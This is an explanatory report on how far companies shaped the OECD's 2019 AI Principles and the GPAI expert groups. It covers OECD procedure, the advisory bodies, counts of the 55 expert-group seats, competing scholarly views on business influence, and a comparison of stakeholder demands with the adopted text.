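# Industry's role in the expert groups of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

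## How companies and other groups take part in the OECD's and GPAI's work on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries. On 22 May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. In June 2020, 15 founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which joined the OECD's AI work in July 2024. Both initiatives relied on expert groups that included people from industry, academia, trade unions, civil society and government. People disagree about whether industry had too large a role in these groups. Judging this requires knowing how the OECD produces its texts and who can take part at each stage.

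### How a Recommendation comes about

The AI Principles are legally a Recommendation. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) allows the organisation to make binding decisions and non-binding recommendations. All its acts derive from the Council, where each member country has one vote. Recommendations need mutual agreement, so any country can block one by objecting. If a country abstains, the others can still adopt the recommendation, but it does not apply to that country. Companies, unions and charities have no vote. The Convention allows the organisation to invite outside bodies to take part in its activities on terms the Council sets, so their access depends on the governments' permission.

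Below the Council, committees of government delegates draft the texts, and a permanent staff (the Secretariat) does research and prepares papers. The Digital Policy Committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024, handles AI. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how the text was developed. In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group to scope the principles. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and produced a final document. The committee's government delegates used this as a proposal from which to write a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it in May.

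An OECD Recommendation carries no legal penalty. The OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects countries that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. Even so, in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes non-OECD members such as China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Any country that wants to join GPAI must now also adhere to the Recommendation. The OECD Council revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and updated the principles in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI.

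It is harder to say how far all this changes what governments do. The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021) covered the committee's output from 2009 to 2020. It rated the committee's direct policy impact as moderate on the quantitative data but more favourably on the qualitative evidence, and singled out the AI Recommendation for its effect on the G20. The OECD was assessing itself, but a text that the G20 took up is still worth trying to influence, whether or not it is binding.

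### The four advisory bodies

Outside groups take part in the committee's work through four recognised channels. The channels for business and trade unions are about as old as the OECD and work across the whole organisation. The OECD added channels for civil society and the internet's technical community in 2009 for its digital work.

The OECD Council set the general rules for consulting outside organisations in a decision of 13 March 1962, reprinted in a directory of OECD bodies (OECD, 2010). An international non-governmental organisation qualified if it had wide responsibilities in economic matters or in one economic sector, had affiliates in all or most member countries, and substantially represented the interests in its field. Qualifying organisations could exchange views with the OECD at meetings, some of which they could request themselves, and could receive certain documents when the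 Secretary-General considered them useful. The preamble stressed consultation with "labour and management". The qualifying conditions suit national federations of employers or unions, but would have been hard for a loose coalition of campaign groups to meet.

Business at OECD is still widely known as BIAC, short for its older name, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee. According to the OECD, it was set up after a 1962 Council decision, solely to act as the organisation's interlocutor with business. Its members are the leading business and employers' federations in all 38 OECD countries and some others. It takes part in the vast majority of OECD committees, in ministerial meetings and in consultations with the ambassadors who sit on the Council. According to its *About Us* page, those federations represent more than 10 million companies, and over 3,000 business representatives are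 active in its policy areas. Members get, among other things, access to many committee and expert group sessions and closed-door exchanges with the OECD and governments. One of its policy groups follows the OECD's digital committee, and its *Digital Policy Committee* page lists the OECD's working party on AI among the bodies that group engages with.

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) began in 1948 as the unions' advisory committee to the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and continued when the OECD took its present form. It has 59 affiliated national union centres in 32 OECD countries and takes part in events ranging from policy committees to ministerial meetings. When the OECD had 30 members, TUAC described itself as having consultative status, with an annual meeting with a liaison committee of Council members and a place as "active observer" in some committees.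 It then had eight staff, and about 400 trade unionists a year attended its own and the OECD's meetings. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3,000 business representatives, because the two come from different years and count slightly different things, but business can probably send many more people.

Civil society (non-governmental organisations such as consumer and digital rights groups) waited much longer for formal recognition. Campaigners had pressed for it since an OECD ministerial conference in Ottawa in 1998. At another in Seoul in June 2008, the OECD's Secretary-General recommended formalising their participation. On 15 January 2009 the OECD's Council added civil society and the internet technical community to the digital committee's terms of reference, as CSISAC's *News* (2009) reported. This led to the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC). Its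 members must endorse a declaration that civil society groups issued in Seoul, show a commitment to the public interest, and represent no business, technical organisation or government entity. Members of its elected steering committee gained access to the draft documents available to the digital committee's members, provided they followed the OECD's disclosure rules.

The Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) won recognition on the same day. In 2007 the OECD had asked the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation concerned with the internet's development, to coordinate the technical community's contribution to the Seoul meeting, and ITAC grew out of that forum. The Internet Society was a founding member and at first ran ITAC's activities (Internet Society, 2011). Because ITAC began in internet policy, "technical community" is not a synonym for AI researchers.

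In day-to-day work, the four groups have much the same standing with the digital committee. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes them as having "seats at the table, access to most documents" and the chance to talk directly with governments. When the Council had the committee evaluated, Business at OECD, TUAC and CSISAC all said they were satisfied with their participation. Business at OECD and TUAC also have a recognised voice in committees on matters such as employment and economic policy, where AI increasingly comes up, but CSISAC does not.

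### From the 2018 expert group to today's GPAI

The bodies that deal with AI have changed several times since 2018, and some of their names overlap.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2018 – February 2019 | The OECD's temporary expert group prepares the proposal for the AI Principles |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts the Principles |
| February 2020 | The OECD launches ONE AI, an informal network of AI experts |
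| June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI, with its own expert group |
| 2022 | The digital committee creates the Working Party on AI Governance |
| July 2024 | GPAI and the OECD's AI work join in an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name |
| February 2026 | The GPAI Council meets in New Delhi |

The most confusing abbreviation is AIGO, which the OECD has used for two bodies. The OECD's list of the 2018–19 participants is headed "OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)", but AIGO now stands for the Working Party on AI Governance. The expert group was temporary and informal, and its participants included people from companies and civil society. The Working Party is a standing official body. As the OECD explains, its members are mainly national AI policy officials nominated by governments; the four advisory bodies also take part in it and nominate experts to ONE AI. A count of company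 employees "on AIGO" can therefore only refer to the expert group.

The abbreviation GPAI also has an unrelated meaning in European Union law, where it stands for "general-purpose AI", models that can perform many different tasks. The partnership began as a Canadian and French plan for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Canada held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2018 and France in 2019 (the Brookings commentary dates each a year too early). The United States at first stayed out, then joined as a founding member in 2020. It supported placing the new body at the OECD, with the AI Principles as its foundation. According to Brookings, the US and other governments insisted from the outset that officials with formal mandates should set norms and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Many of GPAI's experts had expected to make policy recommendations.

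By 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* page describes three governing bodies. A Council of ministers and senior stakeholders gives strategic direction. The Plenary, which meets twice a year, endorses policy outputs, approves the work programme and decides on new members. Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community attend the Plenary as observers, who may speak but take no part in its decisions. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. Representatives of business and civil society take part in it, along with interested governments and GPAI's expert centres. The page does not mention unions or the technical community among the Steering Group's participants.

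### What "balance" can mean

People who call these groups balanced or unbalanced may mean the number of seats, the power to decide or influence on the text. A group can be balanced in one of these ways but not the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Seats are the easiest part of industry's role to count, because the OECD has published lists of participants. Under the OECD's July 2024 terms of reference for ONE AI, each of the four advisory bodies may appoint up to two members to any expert group, the same number as a member country. Further nominees can join as observers, who in practice do what members do, except that members may have priority when space at a physical meeting is short. The co-chairs and the Secretariat can also invite specialists themselves, for instance to correct an imbalance. The limit of two seats per advisory body therefore does not fix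 the share of participants who work for companies. Money also affects who can take part, since the OECD does not pay experts for their time and generally does not cover their travel. In 2009, CSISAC needed a grant from a private foundation to send its members to meetings.

Companies, unions and campaign groups have no formal power to decide in the Council or the GPAI Plenary. The expert groups are advisory and cannot issue official guidance, but they do decide what to recommend. Their terms of reference allow them to do this by "rough consensus", in which a majority of at least half the participants plus one agrees and a minority does not, so the number of seats can matter a good deal. The choice of co-chairs can matter too, because they decide whether to invite a nominee and help to set the group's direction. The Secretariat selects the co-chairs and is supposed to keep a balance among government,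 private sector and civil society. Outside groups have no veto in the OECD's committees, but they do have some leverage. CSISAC says the committees seek agreement among stakeholders as well as member countries, because a standard that overlooks something important to those involved will be harder to put into practice.

Influence on the text is the hardest thing to establish. The preamble of the Recommendation calls for policy that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", which business groups would favour. Its principle on human rights and democratic values also covers "internationally recognised labour rights", which a union would want. Neither phrase shows who asked for it, and a government delegate could have wanted either one without any prompting. Showing influence would require a group's request, an earlier draft without the requested wording, and a later draft with it. These records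 are rarely public. Under the 2024 terms, participants in ONE AI may not disclose their groups' discussions or drafts, and public summaries leave out who said what unless the speaker agrees. Business at OECD tells prospective supporters that its work ensures that private sector views receive due consideration in OECD standards, but it has an incentive to say so because it uses its access to recruit members.

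## Three views on whether industry had too much weight

Few people have published assessments of these expert groups. Most of the praise comes from people who sat in the groups or helped run them. Most of the criticism of business influence concerns AI governance in general, or the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Some observers think business was one voice among several and governments made the decisions. Others think companies had better access and more resources than civil society, which could speak but had little power. A third view is that the larger imbalances lay between rich and poor countries, or between governments and all outside experts.

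### Business as one voice among several

Defenders of the process first point to how the AI Principles were developed. The OECD describes that work as participatory and credits the experts' mix of backgrounds. In a book that draws on the experts' work, it describes their role modestly, writing that their debates "inspired" the Recommendation. An expert from a company could help shape the proposal, but government delegates then wrote the draft, and any member country could have blocked it.

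The best independent support for this account comes from Michal Natorski, a researcher at Maastricht University, who argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that states keep control of AI diplomacy at every stage. They put subjects on the agenda, negotiate the texts and take responsibility for carrying them out, while other groups mostly take part early, through informal consultations. In one of his examples, the OECD, South Korea chaired both the expert group and the committee that received its proposal. According to the OECD's list of participants, Wonki Min, a vice-minister in Korea's science ministry, held both posts. The experts therefore never worked entirely apart from governments. Natorski adds, citing an anonymous interview with a government representative at the OECD, that the chairman steered the debates towards a framework the United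 States could accept. One interview six years after the event is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the United States could have blocked the text.

Some campaigners were also pleased with the result. In *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), published on the day of adoption, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American digital rights group, wrote that civil society groups working through CSISAC "played a key role" in developing the Principles. CSISAC's *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) has the same wording, so it is not an independent judgement. EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, and CSISAC's secretary both sat in the expert group, so they were well placed to know what had happened but also had a reason to claim some credit. Still, campaigners who felt shut out would probably have complained.

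The statement does not compare civil society's influence with that of business, so civil society could have played a key role while companies played a larger one. According to the statement, Rotenberg had written earlier that year that much more remained to be done, including "red lines" for certain uses of AI. He was asking democratic governments to go further, and the statement contains no complaint from him about the expert group's make-up.

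Industry described the outcome much as the OECD did. In July 2019 Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, wrote that the Recommendation reflects the priorities of member countries. A trade association has little to gain from saying that industry wrote the rules, so the post adds little support to the OECD's account.

Andrew Wyckoff gave the most favourable view of the later arrangements in a September 2024 Brookings commentary on GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work. He called the combination of GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network "'multistakeholderism' at its best". He argued that AI is technical enough for governments to need outside expertise, and that the OECD, unlike some international organisations, has a formal way of involving outside groups. He also argued that the merger would give GPAI's work a direct route into the OECD's policy recommendations. A new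 body short of public money, he added, might turn to large technology companies or rich countries, whose contributions come with conditions. The OECD receives regular dues from its members, along with voluntary contributions for particular projects.

According to Brookings' profile of Andrew Wyckoff, he was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation for more than a decade. He oversaw the project that produced the AI Principles and the creation of the working party on AI, and his directorate hosted GPAI. He knows these bodies from the inside, but he is not a neutral judge, because the arrangement he was assessing grew out of his own work. The merger was also only about two months old when he wrote, so his praise was largely a forecast.

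A more basic objection is that formal control may matter less than it seems. Michael Veale, who studies technology law and policy at University College London, made this point about ethics councils and AI principles in general. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that much of the real contest is over how to frame AI regulation, and that later, harder rules tend to follow the early framing. If this is true of the OECD, the months when company experts helped scope the Principles may have mattered more than the Council's vote.

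### Better access for companies

People who think companies had the advantage point to factors outside the vote itself. Business at OECD can send far more people to meetings than the unions can, and CSISAC once needed a grant to send anyone. A company may also reach the OECD by several routes at once.

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada, has made the most direct academic criticism of the OECD's own process in *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, a set of conference-style slides. The slides discuss "digital constitutionalism", meaning attempts to set out rights and limits on power in the digital world. McNeil argues that large technology companies use this language to strengthen their own position. He says they steer the agenda through places in drafting committees and expert groups, submissions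 to consultations, reports from Business at OECD's digital policy group, and the OECD's own AI blog. In his view, the result is a market-centred model of governance that favours flexible rules and resists binding law, and he calls the companies' part in this "constitutionalist theatre".

McNeil shows that companies had many routes into the process, but he does not identify a passage that changed because a company asked for it. Some of his examples also come from well after 2019, such as a 2024 Business at OECD report on implementing the Principles, which he mentions alongside Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and IBM. Defenders of the process could point out that CSISAC and TUAC can use most of the same routes, but business can probably devote more staff time to writing reports and submissions.

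*AI and Global Governance* (Veale, Matus and Gorwa, 2023) makes a broader case, reviewing many kinds of AI governance worldwide without singling out the OECD's expert groups. Part of the review treats governance as a form of lobbying. Veale told Hendrix that a company that looks like a responsible partner gets close to senior policymakers and can then lobby them on related subjects, such as the regulation of online platforms. His co-author Robert Gorwa worried that companies could sign up to principles and carry on as before, because hardly anyone checks whether they comply. But Gorwa also saw some value in such efforts, saying that they bring people together and that their language had become more sophisticated.

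Veale criticised common sets of AI principles for almost entirely leaving out questions of power and competition. The OECD's preamble lists competition among the matters that AI may affect, but none of the five principles for trustworthy AI is about market power. Business lobbying could explain the omission, but so could the preamble's remark that existing competition rules are already relevant to AI.

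Other critics write about a different forum, the AI summits. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues come from a research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies as well as human rights groups. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, civil society sessions were part of the main programme, but the organisers kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, reports similar criticism of the 2025 Paris summit, which invited very few civil society and academic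 organisations. She belongs to the same Delhi centre and writes about the same joint project, so the two pieces are not fully independent.

Only part of this applies to the OECD. Hickok and colleagues put much of the blame on the summits' lack of a permanent secretariat and settled rules for taking part, both of which the OECD has. The distinction between speaking and deciding does apply there, but Business at OECD has no more of a vote than CSISAC, so the distinction is better evidence that outside groups are weak than that companies are strong.

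The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is also about other forums. The researchers looked for signs of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they should restrain. They found 249 cases in 100 articles published around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Arguments that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. These findings make it more plausible that companies also tried to influence the OECD, but they cannot show that companies did so or that they succeeded.

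Critics can also quote the OECD's (2024) submission to the UN's advisory body on AI, which described the OECD's primary function as a forum for expert analysis and sharing best practice, "working with business". That sentence named no other outside group, and the submission listed the protection of human rights law among the UN's strengths. The Working Party on AI Governance considered the document at two meetings, so the wording had at least been put before government delegates. However, the submission was describing how the OECD and the UN could divide their work, and it does not show who prevailed in an expert group.

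Linis-Dinco (2026), writing for the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, made a similar complaint about the OECD's due diligence guidance on responsible AI, published in February 2026. She said that the guidance treats the harms of AI as "manageable business risks". Her criticism concerns the content of the guidance and is not evidence about the membership of the expert groups.

The civil society assessment that deals most closely with the OECD is more favourable than these. In 2024 Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law compared existing institutions that the UN might copy for AI. They thought the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, the online hub linked to the ONE AI network, could serve as inspiration because it brings governments and other groups together. But they wanted it to make clear how those groups take part in decisions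 and affect the results. On this point they praised two UN human rights committees, which have predictable procedures in which submissions from civil society can affect the outcome.

Global Partners Digital and its partner also criticised the Principles for not making human rights their main frame of reference. They feared that an ethical framing could weaken human rights law, which states have already agreed to. In their study, they do not blame business or claim that companies had more seats, though their argument could support the view that business watered down the text. They call for less state influence over the choice of representatives and for more people from poorer parts of the world.

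### Imbalances between countries, and between governments and experts

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) write that the OECD and GPAI principles are gaining momentum without most of the "Global Majority", roughly the countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation. By their count, four of these countries belong to the OECD (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) and five more adhere to its AI Principles without being members (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay). Okolo and Raji want Global Majority countries to help originate the rules, not just sign a finished text. An expert group with equal numbers from companies and campaign groups could still consist almost entirely of people from rich countries.

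Wyckoff's Brookings commentary responds to the charge of exclusivity. GPAI nearly doubled its membership in four years, to 29 countries, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers. The merger added six non-member countries to the OECD's AI work, which then covered 44 countries on six continents. Wyckoff thought this group diverse enough to answer the charge and small enough to get things done. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a later commentary that he co-wrote, argues more generally for a network of bodies over a single central one. Wider membership helps with decisions taken after 2024, but it does not change who was present when the Principles took shape, which is what Okolo and Raji care about most.

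Okolo and Raji's argument gives little support to the view that business influence was unimportant. They also write that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice that other countries then have to follow. They see the power of rich states and large companies as reinforcing each other, though they are describing AI governance as a whole, not the expert groups.

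The argument about governments and experts uses much of the same evidence as the defence of the process but evaluates it differently. If states decide everything important, experts from companies, universities and campaign groups are all in the same weak position. Natorski gives the example of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that negotiated a treaty on AI. Many outside groups contributed to the preparations, but governments held the most sensitive talks without observers, at the request of the United States. GPAI had a related problem, since many of its experts expected to shape policy but governments would not let them. France and Canada, whose centres ran the experts' work, also had more control than other member countries. Natorski relies on Wyckoff's commentary for his criticism of GPAI, so the two count as one source on this point.

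Natorski acknowledges that the argument has a gap, since industry may influence states indirectly, and he calls for more research on how outside groups affect what governments want. A company with no vote in Paris can lobby ministers at home, and a government delegate may then arrive with that company's position. Business can therefore still have a good deal of influence when governments control the OECD's procedure. Unions and campaign groups can lobby at home too, but seldom with the same resources.

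### Points in dispute

The disagreements come down to four points, and different evidence bears on each.

- Who held the seats: defenders of the process point to the range of groups in the room, and critics to the number and resources of the companies. Lists of participants can settle the numbers, though not how much each person contributed. Okolo and Raji would also want a count by country.

- Who chose the experts: Natorski writes that governments nominated them, as did industry, civil society and others "to some extent". Global Partners Digital thinks states have too much say over the choice. Others see the right of business, unions and civil society to nominate their own experts as a safeguard.

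- Who decided: nobody here denies that governments adopted the Principles. The dispute is over how much the experts had already settled when the proposal reached the committee, and over how far companies had influenced the governments themselves.

- Whether the text shows business influence: EPIC emphasised the central place of human rights and democratic values in the Principles, and McNeil sees in the OECD's work a model that suits large technology companies. If Natorski's interviewee is right, there is a further difficulty. France and Canada, by Wyckoff's account, regarded the American approach to AI as strongly pro-market, so a passage that suits business may have come from the effort to satisfy Washington. Only a comparison of the experts' proposal, the groups' demands and the final wording could help to tell these explanations apart.

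## The 2019 AI Principles: who sat in the expert group and what business did

Company employees held between six and nine of the 55 seats in the expert group that prepared the AI Principles, depending on how one classifies a few members. Business at OECD nominated four of them. Governments and the European Commission named 33 people. Company employees were a small minority, though they outnumbered people from civil society groups.

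### The 55 members

The OECD lists each member of the 2018–19 group with the country or advisory body that nominated them, or as an "invited expert". The table counts the members by nomination and then by employer.

| Who named them | Members | Working for companies | Working for civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Business at OECD | 4 | 4 | 0 |
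| CSISAC (civil society) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TUAC (trade unions) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ITAC (internet technical community) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Invited experts | 13 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Total | 55 | 6 to 9 | 4 |

Of the four Business at OECD nominees, Barry O'Brien worked for IBM and Carolyn Nguyen for Microsoft. The OECD gives job titles but no employers for the other two, Ludovic Peran and Norberto Andrade. According to the United States Council for International Business (USCIB), Business at OECD's American affiliate, experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft took part in the group. Peran and Andrade therefore almost certainly came from Google and Facebook, though USCIB does not say which of them worked for which company.

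Among the invited experts, Verity Harding came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and Jason Stanley came from Element AI, a Canadian AI company. They bring the business total to six. Three more are harder to classify. Jack Clark was policy director of OpenAI, which was still a non-profit organisation while the group met. Dudu Mimran was chief technology officer of Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Israel, a corporate research laboratory. Michel Morvan is listed with both Cosmo Tech, a software company, and IRT SystemX, a French research institute. Counting all three as business would bring the total to nine.

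The invitations also raised civil society's numbers, from two members to four. CSISAC nominated Marc Rotenberg of EPIC and its own secretary, Suso Baleato. Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum joined as invited experts.

Business thus had twice as many seats as civil society by nomination, and between one and a half times and a little over twice as many by employer. If the two trade unionists are counted with civil society, each side has four seats by nomination, and six on the narrower count of company employees. Whether the group was balanced therefore depends on which defensible count is used.

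The power to invite mattered more than the advisory bodies' right to nominate. In autumn 2018, TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* described the group as nominees of delegations and advisory committees plus "a handful of invited experts". The group eventually had 13 invited experts, more than the nine nominees of the four advisory bodies combined. The 13 included people from companies and civil society, five researchers from Harvard, MIT and the French institute INRIA, and a UNESCO official.

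Even at nine, company employees made up only about 16% of the group, against 60% for the 33 people named by governments and the Commission. At least five of those 33 worked at universities or research institutes, including two Japanese professors and a lecturer from New Zealand, so the group had more academics than the nominations suggest.

The group was less varied by country than by profession. The governments of 23 countries named members, including three outside the OECD (Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates). Mexico was the only Latin American country to name anyone, and no African government did. This supports the complaint that poorer countries were largely absent when the Principles were being developed.

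### Who led the work

No company employee held a leading post in the expert group. Wonki Min, the Korean vice-minister who also chaired the OECD's digital committee, chaired it. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a researcher at Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute, moderated one of its two subgroups, on what counts as AI. Jim Kurose, from the US National Science Foundation, and Nozha Boujemaa, from INRIA, moderated the other, on the lifecycle of an AI system from design to operation.

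These subgroups probably had the clearest influence on the final text. The OECD later published the experts' work as a scoping paper, whose summary highlights a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for its lifecycle. The Recommendation defines both terms. Companies had an interest in these definitions because a broad definition of AI brings more products under any rule that uses it. They also had some part in the detailed work. Michael Witbrock of IBM Research contributed to the subgroups without being a member, but he is the only one of the 17 additional contributors whom the OECD lists with a technology company.

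### From the first meeting to adoption

Governments had settled some important points before the expert group began work. When the digital committee agreed to form the group in May 2018, it asked for principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI" and planned a Council Recommendation, which is non-binding, for 2019, according to the OECD. The group's instructions therefore already included both the choice of a non-binding instrument and the aim of spreading AI, which suits companies that sell it. Business at OECD already took part in the committee's work and may have encouraged both choices there, but the company experts in the group cannot have been responsible for them.

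Within those limits, much was still open when the group first met in Paris on 24–25 September 2018. TUAC reported that the group's task was to contribute to the scope and content of the principles, which were expected to include democratic and social values, operating requirements for AI systems, and guidelines for government policy. The finished Recommendation covers the same subjects. The group met again in Paris in November, at MIT in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. At this stage a member could propose a new principle, argue for a ban or object to a definition, and needed to persuade only the other experts.

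After Dubai, the government delegates who wrote the draft Recommendation could drop or reword anything in the experts' document. But at most six weeks passed between the February meeting and the special session of 14–15 March at which the committee approved its final draft, so a complete rewrite seems unlikely. This gives some support to the view that the experts had settled much of the substance early. The quick agreement could also be explained by the group's membership, since most of the experts were government nominees and some governments had probably raised their objections inside the group.

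Descriptions of the experts' role differ even on the OECD's own websites. One OECD document calls what they produced a "scoping proposal", while a speaker's profile, OECD's *Barry O'Brien*, refers to "the group that drafted" the Recommendation and Principles. The first description is more reliable because it comes from an account of how the OECD's bodies work and agrees with the background note to the Recommendation. The distinction between a proposal and a legal draft matters less in a short biography.

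The last stage was the Council, where any member country could still have blocked the text. By then outside groups had little left to gain. On the eve of the committee's decision, Rotenberg had urged the OECD to adopt a "bold" framework, as EPIC (2019) reported on 11 March. Business at OECD addressed ministers in May. The OECD circulated the French version of the business statement, BIAC's *Dix priorités phares des entreprises* (2019), as an official Council document on 13 May, nine days before adoption. The statement called the AI guidance essential and did not ask ministers to change it.

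### What each side asked for

While the expert group was at work, Business at OECD set out its requests to governments in *Expanding Digital Opportunities* (2019), a statement for a meeting with ambassadors on 15 January. The statement called the work on AI principles, with input from business and civil society, "critical". Most of its other requests concerned digital policy as a whole: room for companies to innovate, protection of intellectual property, rules that work together across borders, and freer movement of data. In a passage on consumer policy that mentions AI, it asked the OECD to advise governments against regulating technologies that had not reached "market-maturity". It also warned competition authorities not to rush to conclusions about market concentration.

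Civil society had a more specific programme, the Universal Guidelines for AI, which CSISAC promoted at the OECD. Rotenberg (2018), in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, presented them to an OECD meeting on 19 November, when more than 50 organisations and 200 experts had endorsed them. Many of the Guidelines deal with fairness, accountability and transparency, and one gives people a right to have a human make the final decision. Others would forbid secret profiles of individuals and require operators to shut down a system that people can no longer control. Rotenberg thought the most important was perhaps the ban on "unitary scoring", which would stop national governments from giving each person a single score covering many areas of life. He cited China's social credit system as an example of the danger.

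The unions wanted more for workers. TUAC's list from autumn 2018 included human command over AI systems with a right to an explanation, funded help for workers whose jobs change, collective bargaining, audits for bias and security risks, and compulsory testing. TUAC also wanted more public money for research, because public laboratories could not pursue long-term goals as corporate ones could.

The table sets some of these requests beside the text that the Council adopted in 2019.

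| Request | Who made it | What the 2019 text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Room to innovate | Business at OECD | Governments should support an "agile transition" from research to use and allow experiments |
| No regulation of immature technologies | Business at OECD | No such limit; governments should review and adapt their rules |
| Data flows across borders | Business at OECD | Support for sharing data safely, but no commitment on borders |
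| A human decision-maker | Universal Guidelines; TUAC in similar terms | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", where appropriate |
| Explanations of decisions | Universal Guidelines and TUAC | Information that lets people understand an outcome and challenge it if it harms them |
| Bans on unitary scoring and secret profiles | Universal Guidelines | Nothing |
| Shutdown of uncontrollable systems | Universal Guidelines | No duty to shut down; systems should be safe throughout their lifecycle |
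| Help for displaced workers | TUAC | A "fair transition", with training and support |
| Collective bargaining | TUAC | "Social dialogue" and labour rights, but no mention of bargaining |
| Compulsory testing and audits | TUAC | Traceability and continuous risk management, but no compulsory tests |

Each side got part of what it wanted. Business got a policy section friendly to investment and innovation, but not the warning against early regulation or a promise on data flows. Civil society and the unions got much of their language on rights, explanation and work, but lost most clearly on their absolute demands. The Recommendation sets out what companies and other "AI actors" should do, but does not call for any use of AI to be forbidden.

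The wording also leaves those who build and use AI considerable discretion. Four of the five principles make their demands depend on context, and three of those also refer to the "state of art". For example, the transparency principle says a company should give "meaningful information", but how much depends on the situation and on what is technically possible. A company lawyer would welcome this flexibility, and so might a government official trying to write one text for hospitals, banks and video games.

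### Why a match does not prove influence

Business groups claimed credit for the Principles. On the day of adoption, USCIB (2019) announced that its members had "contributed directly" to all five principles and all five policy recommendations, and praised the Principles as "not prescriptive". It later reported that company experts "actively shaped" the Recommendation, a stronger claim than that of the trade association blog that described the text simply as reflecting governments' priorities. But USCIB was also showing its members what their participation had achieved, much as EPIC did when it credited civil society with a key role, and neither organisation identifies a sentence that its people wrote.

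Several groups often wanted the same thing. In May 2019 Business at OECD's *Top 10 business priorities* (2019) asked for "adequate support funds for displaced workers", which is close to TUAC's request. The Recommendation's passage on displaced workers could therefore seem to reflect either group's influence. But the business statement came two months after the committee had approved its draft, so it cannot have caused the passage.

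Industry groups, as well as campaigners, called for safety and fairness. In October 2017, before the expert group existed, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, published its own AI principles. Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* reported that the council accepted the industry's obligation to reduce risks such as biased data and to design safe systems. BSA, a trade association for software companies, described its five "pillars" for responsible AI as closely aligned with the OECD's guidelines. Much of this vocabulary was in common use by 2019, so where two documents agree, one may have influenced the other or both may have drawn on the same debate.

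Governments had their own reasons to want pro-business language. USCIB says the American government, led by the State Department, contributed actively, and three American officials sat in the group. If the government wanted a text that encouraged innovation, the section on investment and experiments could have turned out much the same without any company asking for it. But American companies may also have lobbied the government first.

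The missing bans are the best place to look for business influence, but the evidence is mixed. Companies that sell data or surveillance tools could have had reason to oppose a ban on state scoring, and companies in general may prefer principles without prohibitions. However, Business at OECD's statements from January and May 2019 do not argue against such a ban. A ban would also have restricted the governments that adopted the text, and their reluctance to limit their own powers is at least as plausible an explanation.

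On their own, the published demands suggest that business helped produce a text it could accept and that civil society did not get the red lines it wanted, but they do not show that business removed those red lines.

### Business at OECD after 2019

After the Principles were adopted, debate shifted from their wording to what following them involves, and business was quick to take part. USCIB's representative and people from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Netflix attended when the digital committee met in Paris on 1–2 July 2019 to discuss follow-up work. The delegates commented on a paper on implementation and plans for the AI Policy Observatory, and the Secretariat was to revise both in response. That month the committee, pleased with how the expert group had worked, also agreed to create the informal network that became ONE AI. It has renewed the network's mandate every year since.

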